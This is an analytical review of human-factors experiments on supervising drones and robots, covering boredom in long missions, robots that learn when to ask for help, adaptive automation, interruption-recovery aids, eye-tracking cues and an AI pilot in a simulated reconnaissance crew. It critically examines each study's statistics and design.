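The same MIT laboratory slowed the simulation down to study such patrols. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) published the results in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, and Hart's thesis gives most of the detail. The vehicles moved a tenth as fast, and prompts came every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Only one target appeared each hour during the four-hour mission. Thirty-nine people took part in groups of three, each person running a separate mission, and software failures left usable data from 30. Participants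 had internet access, magazines, snacks, their phones and each other's company, and cameras recorded them throughout.

The mission required less than five minutes of work in the four hours, but people did about 27 minutes on average because they created extra searches, edited targets and replanned without being prompted. They were about equally busy whether they were prompted every 10 minutes or every 30 (*p* = 0.94). Frequent prompts can overload people, but people evidently don't sit idle when prompts are rare.

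Some of that extra work interfered with tracking targets. Busier operators found and destroyed targets more effectively, but each additional percentage point of busy time was associated with 0.64 points less time tracking targets. Hart attributes this to their interventions delaying tracking assignments that the planner would otherwise have made by itself.

Hart also used the video to classify what people were doing. They spent 34% of the time attending only to the mission, 22% watching it while doing something else, such as eating, and 44% not watching it at all. Undivided attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off. Cummings and colleagues report that reaction times to the system's prompts also generally decreased, so people seem to have answered faster even as they watched less.

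Hart examined the eight best performers. The winner, a 19-year-old student, gave the mission undivided attention for 75% of the time in a room where hardly anyone spoke. The runner-up scored almost as well, although he spent about two hours arguing about politics with another participant. He turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour during the argument. When he did, the woman he was arguing with looked at a project on her own laptop instead of at her mission, and she did not make the top eight.

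The total time people spent distracted was a poor guide to how well they performed. The eight best performers were distracted for 41% of the time, compared with 44% for everybody, and six of the eight were distracted for more than a third of the time. Hart and Cummings both come close to suggesting that distraction does no harm if people check back often enough, but the evidence for frequent glances depends heavily on one man, whom Hart singled out after seeing the scores. With so few targets to find, luck must also have affected who scored best.

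Hart concludes that a very low workload need not hurt performance, partly because over a third of the participants destroyed every hostile target in the four-hour mission, which nobody had managed in the ten-minute missions. The comparison favours the four-hour mission because it had only two hostile targets, while the ten-minute missions had five each. Five of the 30 participants destroyed no hostile targets in the four-hour mission.

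The effect of gaming experience also reversed with mission length. People with gaming experience did better in the short missions but were significantly worse at destroying hostile targets in the long ones, which Hart attributes to their need for constant stimulation. An air force that selects operators with a busy half-hour test could therefore choose people who are poorly suited to long, quiet missions.

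### Chimes to bring attention back

If the runner-up did well because of his habit, software might be able to teach it to others. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine MIT students each do two four-hour missions. During one mission, a doorbell-like chime reminded the students to look at the screen. The chimes became more and less frequent in a regular cycle modelled on the runner-up's pattern.

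The chimes didn't help overall. Average scores were somewhat lower with them, though not significantly, and some students found the reminders confusing when they were already working. The students hardly needed reminders, because they were distracted only 12% of the time, far less than the people in the earlier study.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues see some promise in the results of the most distracted student, whose attention rose and fell with the chimes. He scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them. However, his own score was lower with chimes, perhaps because that session came first, so even this case is doubtful.

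The chimes sounded on a timer, regardless of what was happening in the mission. A reminder is more likely to be useful when something needs the operator's help.

### A robot that learned when to ask for help

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained software to decide when a robot exploring unknown ground should ask a person for help. The robot normally found its own way but sometimes got stuck or went round in circles. A person could then place a waypoint on the map for it to walk to.

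The software learned its policy from records of 134 simulated missions. At every time step it had to either request help or carry on, and it learned to estimate which would earn more points in the long run. It based its estimates on the robot's recent movement, the new ground the robot had covered, nearby obstacles and the time since the last request. The team also trained it to predict how much progress the robot would make with and without help.

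The scoring went roughly as follows:

- At each step, the robot gained a point for covering new ground and lost one for covering none.
- A request that led to help and then to progress earned between 6 and 11 points, depending on how much ground the robot gained.
- A request that led to help but no progress lost a point.
- A request that nobody answered lost a point if the robot managed anyway, and gained one if it stayed stuck.

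The resulting policy prompted the operator mostly when the robot was unlikely to get far alone and, among those cases, more often when help was likely to work. The second condition distinguishes it from an ordinary fault alarm, which sounds whether or not the operator can help.

Twenty people, most of them novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot, a Boston Dynamics Spot, outdoors. Each completed three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it followed a fixed rule and asked when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for 10 seconds. In the third, it used the learned policy to decide when to ask. Throughout, participants also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected and accept or reject its labels.

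| Average for 20 people | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests for help | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The robot explored significantly more ground with the learned policy than in either of the other sessions, and participants reported a significantly lower workload. It asked for help about once every 56 seconds, compared with once every 35 seconds under the fixed rule (*p* = 0.04).

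Workload was highest in the session without requests. Fewer interruptions don't always make the job easier, because people who get no alerts have to keep checking. Participants said the requests were most useful while they were busy with the photographs.

The success rates slightly overstate the learned policy's advantage. Jiang and colleagues counted a request as successful if someone helped and the robot then made progress before the next request or the end of the session, so the robot has longer to make that progress when requests are further apart. Multiplying the average number of requests by the average success rate suggests about eight successful requests per session under the fixed rule and seven under the learned policy. The main difference is in unsuccessful requests, which fell from about nine to about four. That fits the lower workload, but it doesn't explain how the robot explored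 14% more ground.

Trust did not differ significantly between the three sessions (*p* = 0.33), nor did ratings of how useful the requests were. Trust was slightly higher with the fixed rule, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because the rule triggered requests when the robot had visibly stopped, which people can easily understand. With 20 people, a difference this small may be due to chance. As in the convoy experiment, though, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that trust was equal.

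### From one walking robot to several drones

In this experiment, the operator helped a single ground robot to move. In aerial surveillance, the operator more often has to judge what a camera has detected, perhaps for several drones at once.

A walking robot that gets stuck can usually stand still until somebody has time for it. A hovering drone uses up its battery while it waits, and a fixed-wing one can't stop at all. A vehicle that a drone has just spotted may also drive away before the operator answers. A late answer would therefore often do more harm with a drone than with a walking robot, and a policy trained on the walking robot would not account for this difference.

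The learning method also depends on knowing quickly whether help worked. Newly explored ground is easy to measure within seconds. In surveillance, the equivalent would be whether the operator's look at a picture led to a correct identification, but nobody may ever find out about missed targets. Designers could train the policy in simulation, where they know every target's location, but the quality of the simulated targets would then limit how good the policy could be.

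With several drones, requests would also compete for the operator's attention. Each request might be justified, but together they could bring back the overload caused by the 30-second prompts. Jiang and colleagues leave this problem to future work. A shared policy would have to weigh the drones' needs against each other and against what the operator was already doing.

The learned policy did not account for how much a request would disrupt the operator, even with only one robot. The rule for setting an alert threshold includes this disruption, but here a request that led to progress earned at least 6 points however busy the operator was. The software had no information about whether the operator was in the middle of checking a photograph or had already noticed that the robot was stuck.

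## Help given only when the operator has missed something

Testing operators during a mission is one way to find out what they have noticed. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, built such a test into a simulation and used the result to decide whether software should take over part of the operator's work. This is adaptive automation, in which the machine's share of the work changes with the situation or the person. In most of the experiments on levels of authority, the researchers fixed that share before each mission.

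### Aid that depends on missed changes

Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 each completed twelve five-minute missions with one drone and one ground robot. The drone came across 20 possible targets per mission, and participants had six seconds to zoom in on each and identify it. The robot stopped seven times and waited until the participant sent it on or gave it a new route. Participants also had to respond to their own call sign on the radio and answer questions about the mission, such as whether there were enemy troops in a certain area.

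Eight times per mission, at unpredictable moments, an icon on the map jumped to a new position. Participants pressed the space bar if they noticed. After the fourth jump, about halfway through, the mission continued in one of three ways:

- **Manual.** Participants carried on without help.
- **Static aid.** Software took over identifying the drone's targets for the rest of the mission.
- **Adaptive aid.** The software took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the four jumps.

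Neither aid pointed out the jumps. Both removed a different task, which left participants more attention for the map.

| Average for 16 people | Manual | Static aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation awareness questions answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

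Both aids were significantly better than manual control on all three measures. Adaptive aid was also significantly better than static aid for map changes and workload, but not for situation awareness, which the researchers tested with only two questions in each half.

A busy person relieved of one of four tasks should do better at the others, so the advantage over manual control is easy to believe. The advantage of adaptive over static aid is much harder to explain, because participants received almost the same treatment in both conditions. In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, the aid came on at the same point as the static aid and did the same job. It stayed off in the other four. Even if participants had noticed every jump in those four missions, and had done no better than with static aid in the rest, the adaptive average would have been 46.5%.

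Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the difference to help that responds to individual need. But the results stayed the same when they excluded participants who had not received the aid, so responding to need can't be the cause. Chance or some other difference between the missions must explain it. A fairer comparison would give some people a harder mission and others an easier one, so that about half needed help. It would provide the static aid in as many missions as the adaptive aid, but regardless of how people were performing.

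Four jumps are also too few to identify who needs help. Someone who notices half of all jumps in the long run will notice fewer than two out of four about 31% of the time, and would then get the aid by chance.

The same problem affects another of the paper's findings. In the easier missions, the 13 people whose low scores had triggered the aid caught up with the three who had managed without it. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that adaptive aid evens out differences between people. Some of the gap would have closed anyway, because people who score unusually low or high on four events tend to score closer to average on the next four.

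### Signs of overload

Real operators are unlikely to press a key whenever they notice something on the map, so the software needs another way to detect how they are coping. Parasuraman and colleagues list several. Software can react to mission events, such as the start of an attack, but this simple method does not account for the operator's condition. It can also follow a model that predicts when most people will struggle, or monitor the operator's heart rate, brain activity or eye movements.

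In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Breslow and colleagues (2014) used eye-tracking to predict when a drone operator would become overloaded. In their experiment at the US Naval Research Laboratory, each person sent five simulated drones to their destinations while keeping them out of danger areas. Software could use predictions of overload to determine when to take over a task or hold back a message.

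Lim, Choi and Yang (2019) at Kookmin University in Seoul drew on that experiment to design a control station for six drones, described in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*. Thirty people used both an ordinary station and the new one. In each ten-minute session they had 170 tasks, about one every 3.5 seconds. Whenever a drone entered a marked zone, they had to look for a target in a photograph and click one of two buttons before the drone left.

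The new station recommended which drone to deal with first, based on the time left for each task, where the operator was looking and how long they usually took. For example, an operator who needs three seconds per task should start one with four seconds left rather than one with two. The station also displayed the remaining time as a number, and turned a time bar and part of the screen red when time was short.

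| Average for 30 people | Ordinary station | New station |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.20 s | 2.93 s |
| Tasks completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 88.4% | 90.4% |

All three gains were statistically significant but small, amounting to about three more correct tasks out of 170. There was little room for improvement, and Lim and colleagues say the tasks should have been harder.

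The experiment provides little evidence about the value of eye-tracking. Only the recommendation used gaze, while the countdown and the colours showed everyone the same information. Participants found the red screen the most helpful feature and gave the recommendation one of the lowest ratings. The countdown and colours could have produced the whole gain without an eye-tracker.

The evidence that workload fell is also weak. Participants' pupils were 3% smaller with the new station, which the researchers interpret as a sign of lower workload. But pupils also shrink in brighter light, and the new station changed the colours on the screens. Practice may also have contributed if participants used the ordinary station first. The paper gives that order in its account of the procedure, but its results section describes the order as random.

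### What an interruption does

An operator can also miss a change because they were dealing with something else. Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008), in *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations*, describe an interruption as a sequence that starts with a signal, such as a ringing phone. The person may then have a few seconds before turning away from the task, and people who use this time to prepare get back to work faster. The resumption lag is the time between the end of the interruption and the person's return to the task.

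A person's memory of a task fades while they are away from it. In a live mission, aircraft also move and new threats may appear, so a returning drone operator has to work out what has changed before deciding what to do.

People often fail to notice a change, even a large one, when it coincides with a flash, a blank screen or an eye movement. Psychologists call this change blindness. Parasuraman and colleagues measured it in a preliminary experiment with 16 unaided participants, who noticed 35% of the icon jumps that occurred while they were identifying the drone's targets. They noticed only 13% when the ground robot stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment as the jump.

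Sasangohar (2009), in *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)*, gives an example of a short interruption with serious consequences. An air traffic controller interrupted the crew of a Northwest airliner during their preflight checks, and the crew never finished the checklist. The flaps were in the wrong position, and the aircraft crashed after take-off.

Interruptions may harm some parts of situation awareness more than others. *Interruptions in Multi-Vehicle Supervision (DRACO)*, a NASA presentation by Chancey and Politowicz (2024), describes a study in which students watched up to three videos of vehicles. Students who were interrupted understood the situation less well, but they were not significantly worse at recalling its individual elements. Chancey and Politowicz planned to vary the length and frequency of interruptions for 30 people who had piloted aircraft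 or drones, and they expected longer interruptions to do more harm.

Blocking interruptions is rarely a solution. Sasangohar, Scott and Donmez (2013) point out in *Interruption management and recovery in time-critical supervisory-level tasks* that a call may contain information the supervisor needs for the next decision. Calls and messages are also a large part of the job. According to DRONELIFE, research presented in July 2025 to a working group on supervising several drones found that communication affected workload more than the number of drones did.

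### A timeline for catching up

To study how people recover, researchers at MIT built a small command centre with a simulated mission. The participant plays a commander who must get a political convoy through hostile territory. Three simulated operators search the area with drones, and a separate strike team destroys the threats they find. The commander follows the mission on three large wall screens, which include a map, and uses a tablet to give orders such as stopping the convoy, changing its route, replacing a lost drone or asking a surveillance aircraft to check the road ahead. The convoy's "health" starts at 100% and falls when it comes under attack or has to wait.

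Scott and colleagues added a timeline to the tablet to help commanders catch up after an interruption. It showed the past ten minutes and a forecast of the next five. Icons marked attacks on the convoy, lost drones, broken communication links and "late strikes", in which the strike team would reach a threat only after the convoy had come within its range. Touching most icons showed more detail on the wall map for five seconds, such as where an attack had happened.

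Earlier research had suggested using a list of events to show operators what they missed. Sasangohar describes an experiment in which a fast replay of the missed period helped people very little, apparently because they overlooked changes in the replay too. A table listing the changes helped people find more changes and find them faster.

In the first test of the timeline, 12 people carried out the mission, some with the timeline and some without. The experimenters called each of them away three times to do a one-minute puzzle in another room. The timeline had no significant effect on recovery time or on the quality of decisions. Officer cadets who had it took an average of 25 seconds longer to recover than cadets who didn't, but only six cadets took part.

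Only two participants touched the timeline. Many relied on their memory of the map, which worked well enough after a minute away. Some also disliked looking back and forth between the tablet and the wall.

Sasangohar then made the mission harder and the interruptions longer. Twenty-four people, half of them with military training, did the mission both with and without the timeline. During each interruption, they spent two minutes searching a world map for a place while the experimenter chatted to them and gave hints. They took an average of 9.8 seconds to make their first decision after returning with the timeline, compared with 28.0 seconds without it (*p* < 0.0001). They also made significantly better decisions with the timeline, so they hadn't just acted in haste.

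This time all the participants used the timeline, and half of them said they also used it when nobody had interrupted them. The different result may be due to the longer absence, the harder mission or the better training. Sasangohar changed all three at once, so it is unclear from the two tests which mattered most. People may need a record of events only when too much has happened for them to remember and compare.

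Fourteen more people compared the tablet version with a version on the wall map that showed only two minutes of history. Most preferred the map version, but on average they recovered no faster with it. They tended to be slower with it when the decision was simple and faster when it was complex. In the Danish experiment with straying robots, several participants also wanted their warnings on the map. These results suggest that moving the warnings there might please operators without speeding them up.

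The journal article *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014) also describes the timeline, and reports that people recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately with it on a separate display. But a timeline lists the same events whether or not the commander has already seen them, and it helps only if the commander thinks to check it.

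### Cues for changes the commander hasn't looked at

Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, used a version of the same convoy mission at Texas A&M University to test cues that appear only when the commander seems to have missed something. An eye-tracker in front of the map recorded where the commander was looking. When something critical happened, such as the loss of a drone, the system waited three seconds, then showed a cue only if the commander had not looked at the relevant part of the display. The cue could be a written message, a change of colour or a blinking red box.

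The aim was to avoid cluttering the display with things the commander already knew. Jei and colleagues mention an experiment on surveillance images in which people identified important details better when software highlighted only the most relevant items than when it highlighted every person and vehicle.

Twenty-five people, mostly cadets, took part, and their average age was 22. Each did one mission with the cues and one without, and the order varied between people. During both missions, the researchers took them away from the screens twice for other tasks, such as finding coordinates on a map. Two people had no usable data from the mission with cues because the researchers couldn't calibrate the eye-tracker for them.

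Jei and colleagues combined three results into a score from 0 to 100. The convoy's remaining health counted for 50%, the time to complete the mission for 35% and the number of late strikes the commander reported for 15%. Participants scored significantly higher with the cues (*p* = 0.013).

The researchers acknowledge that nobody has validated this score as a measure of human performance. They also don't report its three parts separately, so it is unclear whether the cues made the convoy safer or mainly helped it arrive sooner. One cue, a flashing box around late strikes, would directly help people score points for reporting them.

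The cues had no significant effect on how long people took to make their first decision after an interruption. The median fell from 11 seconds to 7 for complex decisions but rose from 4 to 5 for simple ones. The map in the new experiment included a recovery timeline with or without the cues, so the cues had to improve on an aid that had cut recovery time by almost two thirds in 2009.

The eye-tracking data add little about how the cues worked. With the cues, people looked at the convoy's health bar for a median of 13 seconds instead of 19. Jei and colleagues suggest that the convoy was in trouble less often, so people had less reason to check it. But this was one of 16 comparisons between the two conditions, only two of which were significant, and chance alone would produce about one significant result.

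### Cues that people didn't notice

Jei and colleagues report that 88% of participants did not notice the cues. They present this as good news, because people in other studies have found conspicuous alerts annoying. They also suggest that the cues may have influenced people unconsciously.

A simpler explanation is that none of the listed interview questions is about the cues themselves. The closest one is whether participants noticed anything different between the two missions. Both missions were full of messages, icons and colours, so a commander could read a message about a lost drone, send a replacement and later not remember that the other mission had no such messages.

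Some participants used the cues. One recalled that a message about a destroyed drone had led them to check whether the drone had been covering a critical area. Another said that without the messages, they would probably have replaced drones later.

The paper doesn't report how many cues appeared, how often people looked at them or what they did next. The system could have recorded all of this. Higher scores in missions where people looked at a cue and acted on it would be good evidence that the cues caused the improvement. If hardly any cues appeared, the improvement would need another explanation.

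### How much was practice?

The higher score with the cues depended on the order of the missions. People who had the cues in their second mission scored much higher with them (*p* < 0.001), but people who had them in their first mission scored about the same in both (*p* = 0.770). Practice is an obvious possible explanation, because people are likely to do better on their second attempt at a complicated mission.

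Suppose that the cues add *A* points to a person's score and that practice adds *P* points to the second mission. The difference between a person's scores with and without the cues is then

- *A* + *P* if the cues came second, because practice and the cues both helped in the same mission;
- *A* − *P* if the cues came first, because practice helped in the mission without them.

The average of the two differences is *A*, so varying the order removes the effect of practice from the overall comparison. If the cues and practice each added 5 points, the first group would gain 10 points with the cues and the second group would gain nothing. The experiment showed roughly this pattern. Jei and colleagues report a significant interaction between the cues and their order (*p* = 0.035), which in this design means that people did better in their second mission.

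People who started with the cues scored slightly higher with them than without, though not significantly. If practice were the only cause, *A* would be zero, and these people would have scored clearly lower with the cues. The results therefore fit a real benefit from the cues, about as large as the benefit of having done the mission once before.

This reasoning assumes that the two effects add together, which may be wrong. The cues might help only people who already know the mission well enough to act on them, as Jei and colleagues suggest. A beginner who learns that a drone is gone may not know how to respond.

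It is also possible that the cues taught people where to look. Someone who started with cues could have used this knowledge to do well in the second mission without them. In that case, the cues would have helped both groups, but the comparison would hide the benefit in one of them.

Comparing only the first missions would avoid all effects of practice, but it would leave about a dozen people in each group, too few to detect a modest benefit. Jei and colleagues recommend a new experiment in which each person works either with the cues or without them. It would be best to train everyone until their scores stop rising, since real commanders would not be doing the mission for the first or second time.

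### Looking is not the same as understanding

The cues were meant to alert commanders to changes they didn't know about, but the eye-tracker measured only where they looked. A person can look straight at something and fail to take it in, particularly when thinking about something else. If a commander was looking at the right part of the screen for another reason, the system would show no cue, even if the commander hadn't noticed the change.

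The system can also make the opposite error and give an unnecessary cue. The commander may have seen the change from the corner of their eye, heard about it from a colleague or been about to look when the three seconds ran out. The eye-tracker is used to detect gaps in the commander's knowledge, and like any detector it can miss real problems and raise false alarms.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 critical changes occur and the commander fails to register 40 of them. The commander never looks at 30 of those in time, and looks at the other 10 without taking them in. The commander registers the remaining 60 changes, but 10 of those without looking at them in the first three seconds.

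| | Cue for every change | Cue only without a look |
|---|---|---|
| Cues shown | 100 | 40 |
| Cues about something the commander had missed | 40 | 30 |
| Missed changes with no cue | 0 | 10 |

With the eye-tracker, three quarters of the cues tell the commander something new, compared with 40% without it. In return for 60 fewer cues, the commander gets no help with 10 missed changes. If *C* is again the cost of an interruption and *L* the loss from a missed change, the eye-tracker is worthwhile when

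60 × *C* > 10 × *L*, or equivalently *L* < 6 × *C*.

If a missed change is as bad as 20 interruptions, as in the earlier examples, showing a cue for every change would be better. But commanders who see many unnecessary cues may start to ignore them, as people did with false alarms. If they acted on 60% of the cues when every change produced one, they would catch 24 of the 40 missed changes, compared with 27 if they acted on 90% of the more selective cues.

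Monitoring commanders' actions may be better than asking them to confirm that they have understood each change, which would add work, as the space bar did in the 2009 experiment. If the convoy is approaching a known threat and the commander has neither stopped it nor changed its route, a warning makes sense regardless of where the commander has been looking. This approach works only for changes that call for a particular action within a known time.

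In a real command centre, the commander may not be facing the screen. The eye-tracker covered the map, but the commander also used two other wall screens and a table display. Someone looking elsewhere would miss a visual cue on the map, so Jei and colleagues are now testing sounds. A sound would reach more people but would also be harder to ignore when unnecessary.

Operators might also change their behaviour once they knew about the cues. Parasuraman, Lim and Jei and their colleagues did not measure trust, and most of Jei's participants apparently didn't know that the cues existed, so they could hardly have depended on them. An operator who did know could start waiting for them, as many of the Aalborg novices did with their warnings. That operator could then miss a change if the system didn't classify it as critical, or if their gaze happened to fall on it and the system wrongly recorded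 it as noticed.

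## An AI crew member that waits to be asked

Timelines and eye-trackers help people catch up on what they have missed. Crew members often do this for each other by passing on information before anyone asks. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, tested whether software could take part in such a crew by making it the pilot of a simulated reconnaissance drone, with people in the other two roles. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the software, and most of the participants came from Arizona State University and the surrounding area.

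### What each crew member has to send

The crew photographs a series of targets in missions of up to 40 minutes. The pilot controls the drone's course, altitude and speed, the navigator plans the route, and the photographer operates the camera. They communicate only by text chat.

For every target, the navigator first has to send the pilot the target's name, any speed and altitude limits, and how close the drone must come. The pilot and the photographer then agree on an altitude and speed that suit the camera settings. After taking the picture, the photographer tells the other two whether it is good enough, so that the team can move on or try again.

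Crew members can share this information by pushing it (sending it before anyone asks) or pulling it (asking for it). Pushing saves time, but the sender has to anticipate what the others will need and when.

In this invented example, a crew has just photographed target A, and target B is 90 seconds away. Each message takes 10 seconds to reach its reader, roughly the average delay that Cooke and colleagues measured in an earlier experiment with text chat. In the first version, the navigator immediately sends "Next is B, a target, speed 50 to 200, radius 5". In the second, the navigator waits until the pilot asks "Where next?" after a minute, then takes 20 seconds to type the same details.

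| | Navigator pushes | Pilot has to pull |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot asks for the next target | – | 1:00 |
| Navigator sends the details | 0:00 | 1:30 |
| Pilot reads them and turns towards B | 0:10 | 1:40 |
| Photographer sends the altitude needed | 0:20 | 1:50 |
| Pilot reads it and starts to climb | 0:30 | 2:00 |
| Drone reaches B | 1:40 | 3:10 |

The photographer can't request an altitude without knowing the next target, so one late message delays all three crew members. If this happened at each of 12 targets, the crew would lose 18 of its 40 minutes.

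### Three kinds of pilot

The software pilot was a cognitive model, a program that imitates the steps of human thinking. Its makers built it in ACT-R, a framework psychologists developed to simulate processes such as memory and learning. The pilot had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words.

The AI pilot flew well when simple programs performed the other two crew roles. Over 120 test runs, it averaged 889 out of 1,000 on the pilot's individual score, which falls when the pilot strays off course, visits waypoints in the wrong order or sets off warnings. Human pilots later averaged about 765.

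Working with people was harder because the software could process only a limited range of English. The researchers gave the navigator and the photographer sample messages to imitate, with full sentences and all the details of a waypoint in one message. If a navigator split the details over two messages and the photographer sent an altitude in between, the software might apply that altitude to the wrong waypoint. The software was also unlikely to recognise "haere" as a misspelling of "H-area".

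Cooke and colleagues compared 30 crews that each flew five missions. The pilot was the software in ten crews, a person who was inexperienced like the other two members in another ten, and a trained experimenter in the last ten. The experimenter followed a script for sending and requesting information at the right moments.

| Average | Software pilot | Ordinary human pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
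|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's individual score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

The mission score depends mostly on how many good photographs the crew takes per minute. Crews with the experimenter scored significantly higher than the other two kinds of crew, which did not differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.18). Crews with the experimenter also improved over the missions, while those with the software got worse.

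The efficiency score starts at 1,000 for each target. It falls by one point for every second the drone spends within range of the target, and by 200 if the photograph is bad or missing. Crews with the software as pilot were significantly less efficient than those with an ordinary human pilot. The 46-point gap could mean an extra 46 seconds at every target, or one more failed photograph for about every four targets.

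The researchers also introduced unexpected events, such as a new target in the middle of a mission. Crews with the experimenter had about four times the odds of handling these successfully compared with crews with an ordinary pilot, and about seven times the odds compared with crews with the software. The difference between crews with the software and crews with an ordinary pilot was not significant (*p* = 0.19).

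In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), McNeese, Demir and colleagues conclude that crews with the software performed as well as all-human crews on the mission score, but ten crews of each kind are too few to show that the scores are equal. The software also stopped interacting with its crew in 4 of its 50 missions, even though the people had written to it correctly. Cooke and colleagues treated those four scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. This is reasonable for studying how people work with functioning software, but anyone deciding whether to use it as a pilot would have to count those missions.

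### How the pilot's habits spread

As crews gain experience, they usually learn to volunteer more information and ask for less. Over the five missions, the number of questions about other members' status fell by almost half in the ordinary crews but hardly changed in the crews with the AI member.

| Average messages per mission | Software pilot | Ordinary human pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
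| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, describe this as entrainment, in which one member's way of communicating changes how the others communicate. They write that the software had information about its own needs but did not have information about its teammates' needs in time. It did little to prompt people to volunteer information, and they volunteered less. Crews working with the experimenter, who requested and sent information early, exchanged the most updates.

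The averages seem to cover whole crews, including the pilot. Some of the missing updates may therefore be ones the software never sent, and the figures can't show how much less the two people volunteered.

The published counts don't fit well with the researchers' further claim that the software's crews pulled more than they pushed. At the midpoint of the first and last missions, these crews sent about 2.6 status updates for every question about status, compared with about 1.8 for crews with an ordinary pilot and 1.7 for those with the experimenter. The counts leave out suggestions and plans, which the same group later classed as pushing, so including them would raise these ratios. It would be more accurate to say that the software's crews exchanged less information of both kinds and had to repeat themselves more often.

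The 2019 paper also measured how regular each crew's pattern of messages was from minute to minute. Crews with the software were the most regular and ordinary crews the least. Crews with the experimenter fell in between and performed best, which the paper takes as a sign that crews need some stability and some flexibility. However, part of the regularity in the software crews came from periods when nobody sent a message. The experimenter's script could also have produced both the moderate regularity and the good performance, without one causing the other.

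### Poor language or poor anticipation?

A pilot that understands little English and a pilot that doesn't anticipate can delay a crew in much the same way, because people have to repeat information or send it late. The test runs show that flying was not the main problem, since the software's score dropped from 889 with simple programs as teammates to 608 with people. But those programs presumably sent the right information in the right form and on time, so we can't tell from the drop which of the two weaknesses caused it.

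Good language is clearly not enough for a crew to perform well. Crews with ordinary human pilots scored far below crews with the experimenter as pilot, even though all the pilots used English without difficulty. Timing is the likely reason, but the experimenter was also a better pilot.

The software's poor language skills must have done some harm as well. It sometimes malfunctioned when messages were ambiguous, and its crews made the most repeated requests. Having to write complete, correctly spelled messages may also have discouraged people from sending information they weren't sure the pilot needed. If so, the software's language problems caused some of what looks like a failure to anticipate.

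People's expectations are a third possible cause. *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) examined an earlier experiment with 20 crews in which every pilot was an untrained person who could write freely. Half the crews were told that the pilot was software, and the other half that it was a person in another location. Mission scores were almost identical, but the paper reports that crews who believed they had a software pilot planned less and photographed targets less efficiently. Beliefs about the pilot therefore seem to have changed how the crews worked, even though the pilots' language was normal.

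It is less clear that people neglected the supposed software. Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, reported from early observations that crews ignored it and wrote to it tersely. In the final data, those crews sent slightly more messages than the other crews (109 per mission against 102, not a significant difference) and rated the pilot more highly. Nine in ten of the people told that the pilot was software said afterwards that they had at some point suspected it was human. The researchers think the question may have prompted that answer, but if many people did see through the story, the experiment would tend to understate the effect of believing it.

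A fairer test of anticipation would keep the machine's language the same and change only when it communicates. Edgar, Aygun and colleagues come close to this in *Towards Genuine Robot Teammates*, which used two simulated robots on a spaceship where power tubes kept breaking down. Only the person could switch a tube off, and only a robot could then repair it. All the robots patrolled by themselves and used the same speech system. Reactive robots gave information only when the person asked. Active ones reported damage, and proactive ones also offered to repair it and reminded the person to switch off the tube.

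People performed better with proactive robots than with reactive ones. Changes in their pupils also suggested a lower workload, though pupil size is an indirect measure. These results support the idea that anticipation helps even when language stays the same. But the proactive robots also kept track of unfinished jobs for the person, so the benefit didn't come only from sending information earlier.

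To avoid pushing the person too much, the robots shared a record of what either of them had already said. If one robot had reported a damaged tube 15 seconds earlier, the other would not mention it again. After 35 seconds it would, or sooner if the tube was about to fail permanently.

### Teaching a crew by example

If a pilot that waits makes its crew wait, one that asks early might get them to act sooner. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested this with 30 crews in the drone simulation in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*. Two people in each crew believed that their pilot was software, but it was an experimenter who followed a script and used limited language. This let the researchers stage failures at chosen moments.

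Ten crews received ordinary training. Another ten received coordination training. Their introductory slides encouraged them to share essential information, and in just one practice mission, the AI pilot requested missing information after 20 seconds instead of 60 and sent its own information sooner. The last ten crews received training about the pilot's faults, which the researchers hoped would keep trust realistic.

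All the crews then flew five missions. The researchers measured how well they anticipated each other's needs with a simple ratio:

anticipation ratio = messages that push information / messages that pull it.

Crews with coordination training had a significantly higher ratio than the other two groups. Johnson, Demir and colleagues found in an earlier paper, *Training and Verbal Communications in Human Autonomy Teaming*, that crews pulled about equally often under all three kinds of training, so the higher ratio probably reflects more pushing.

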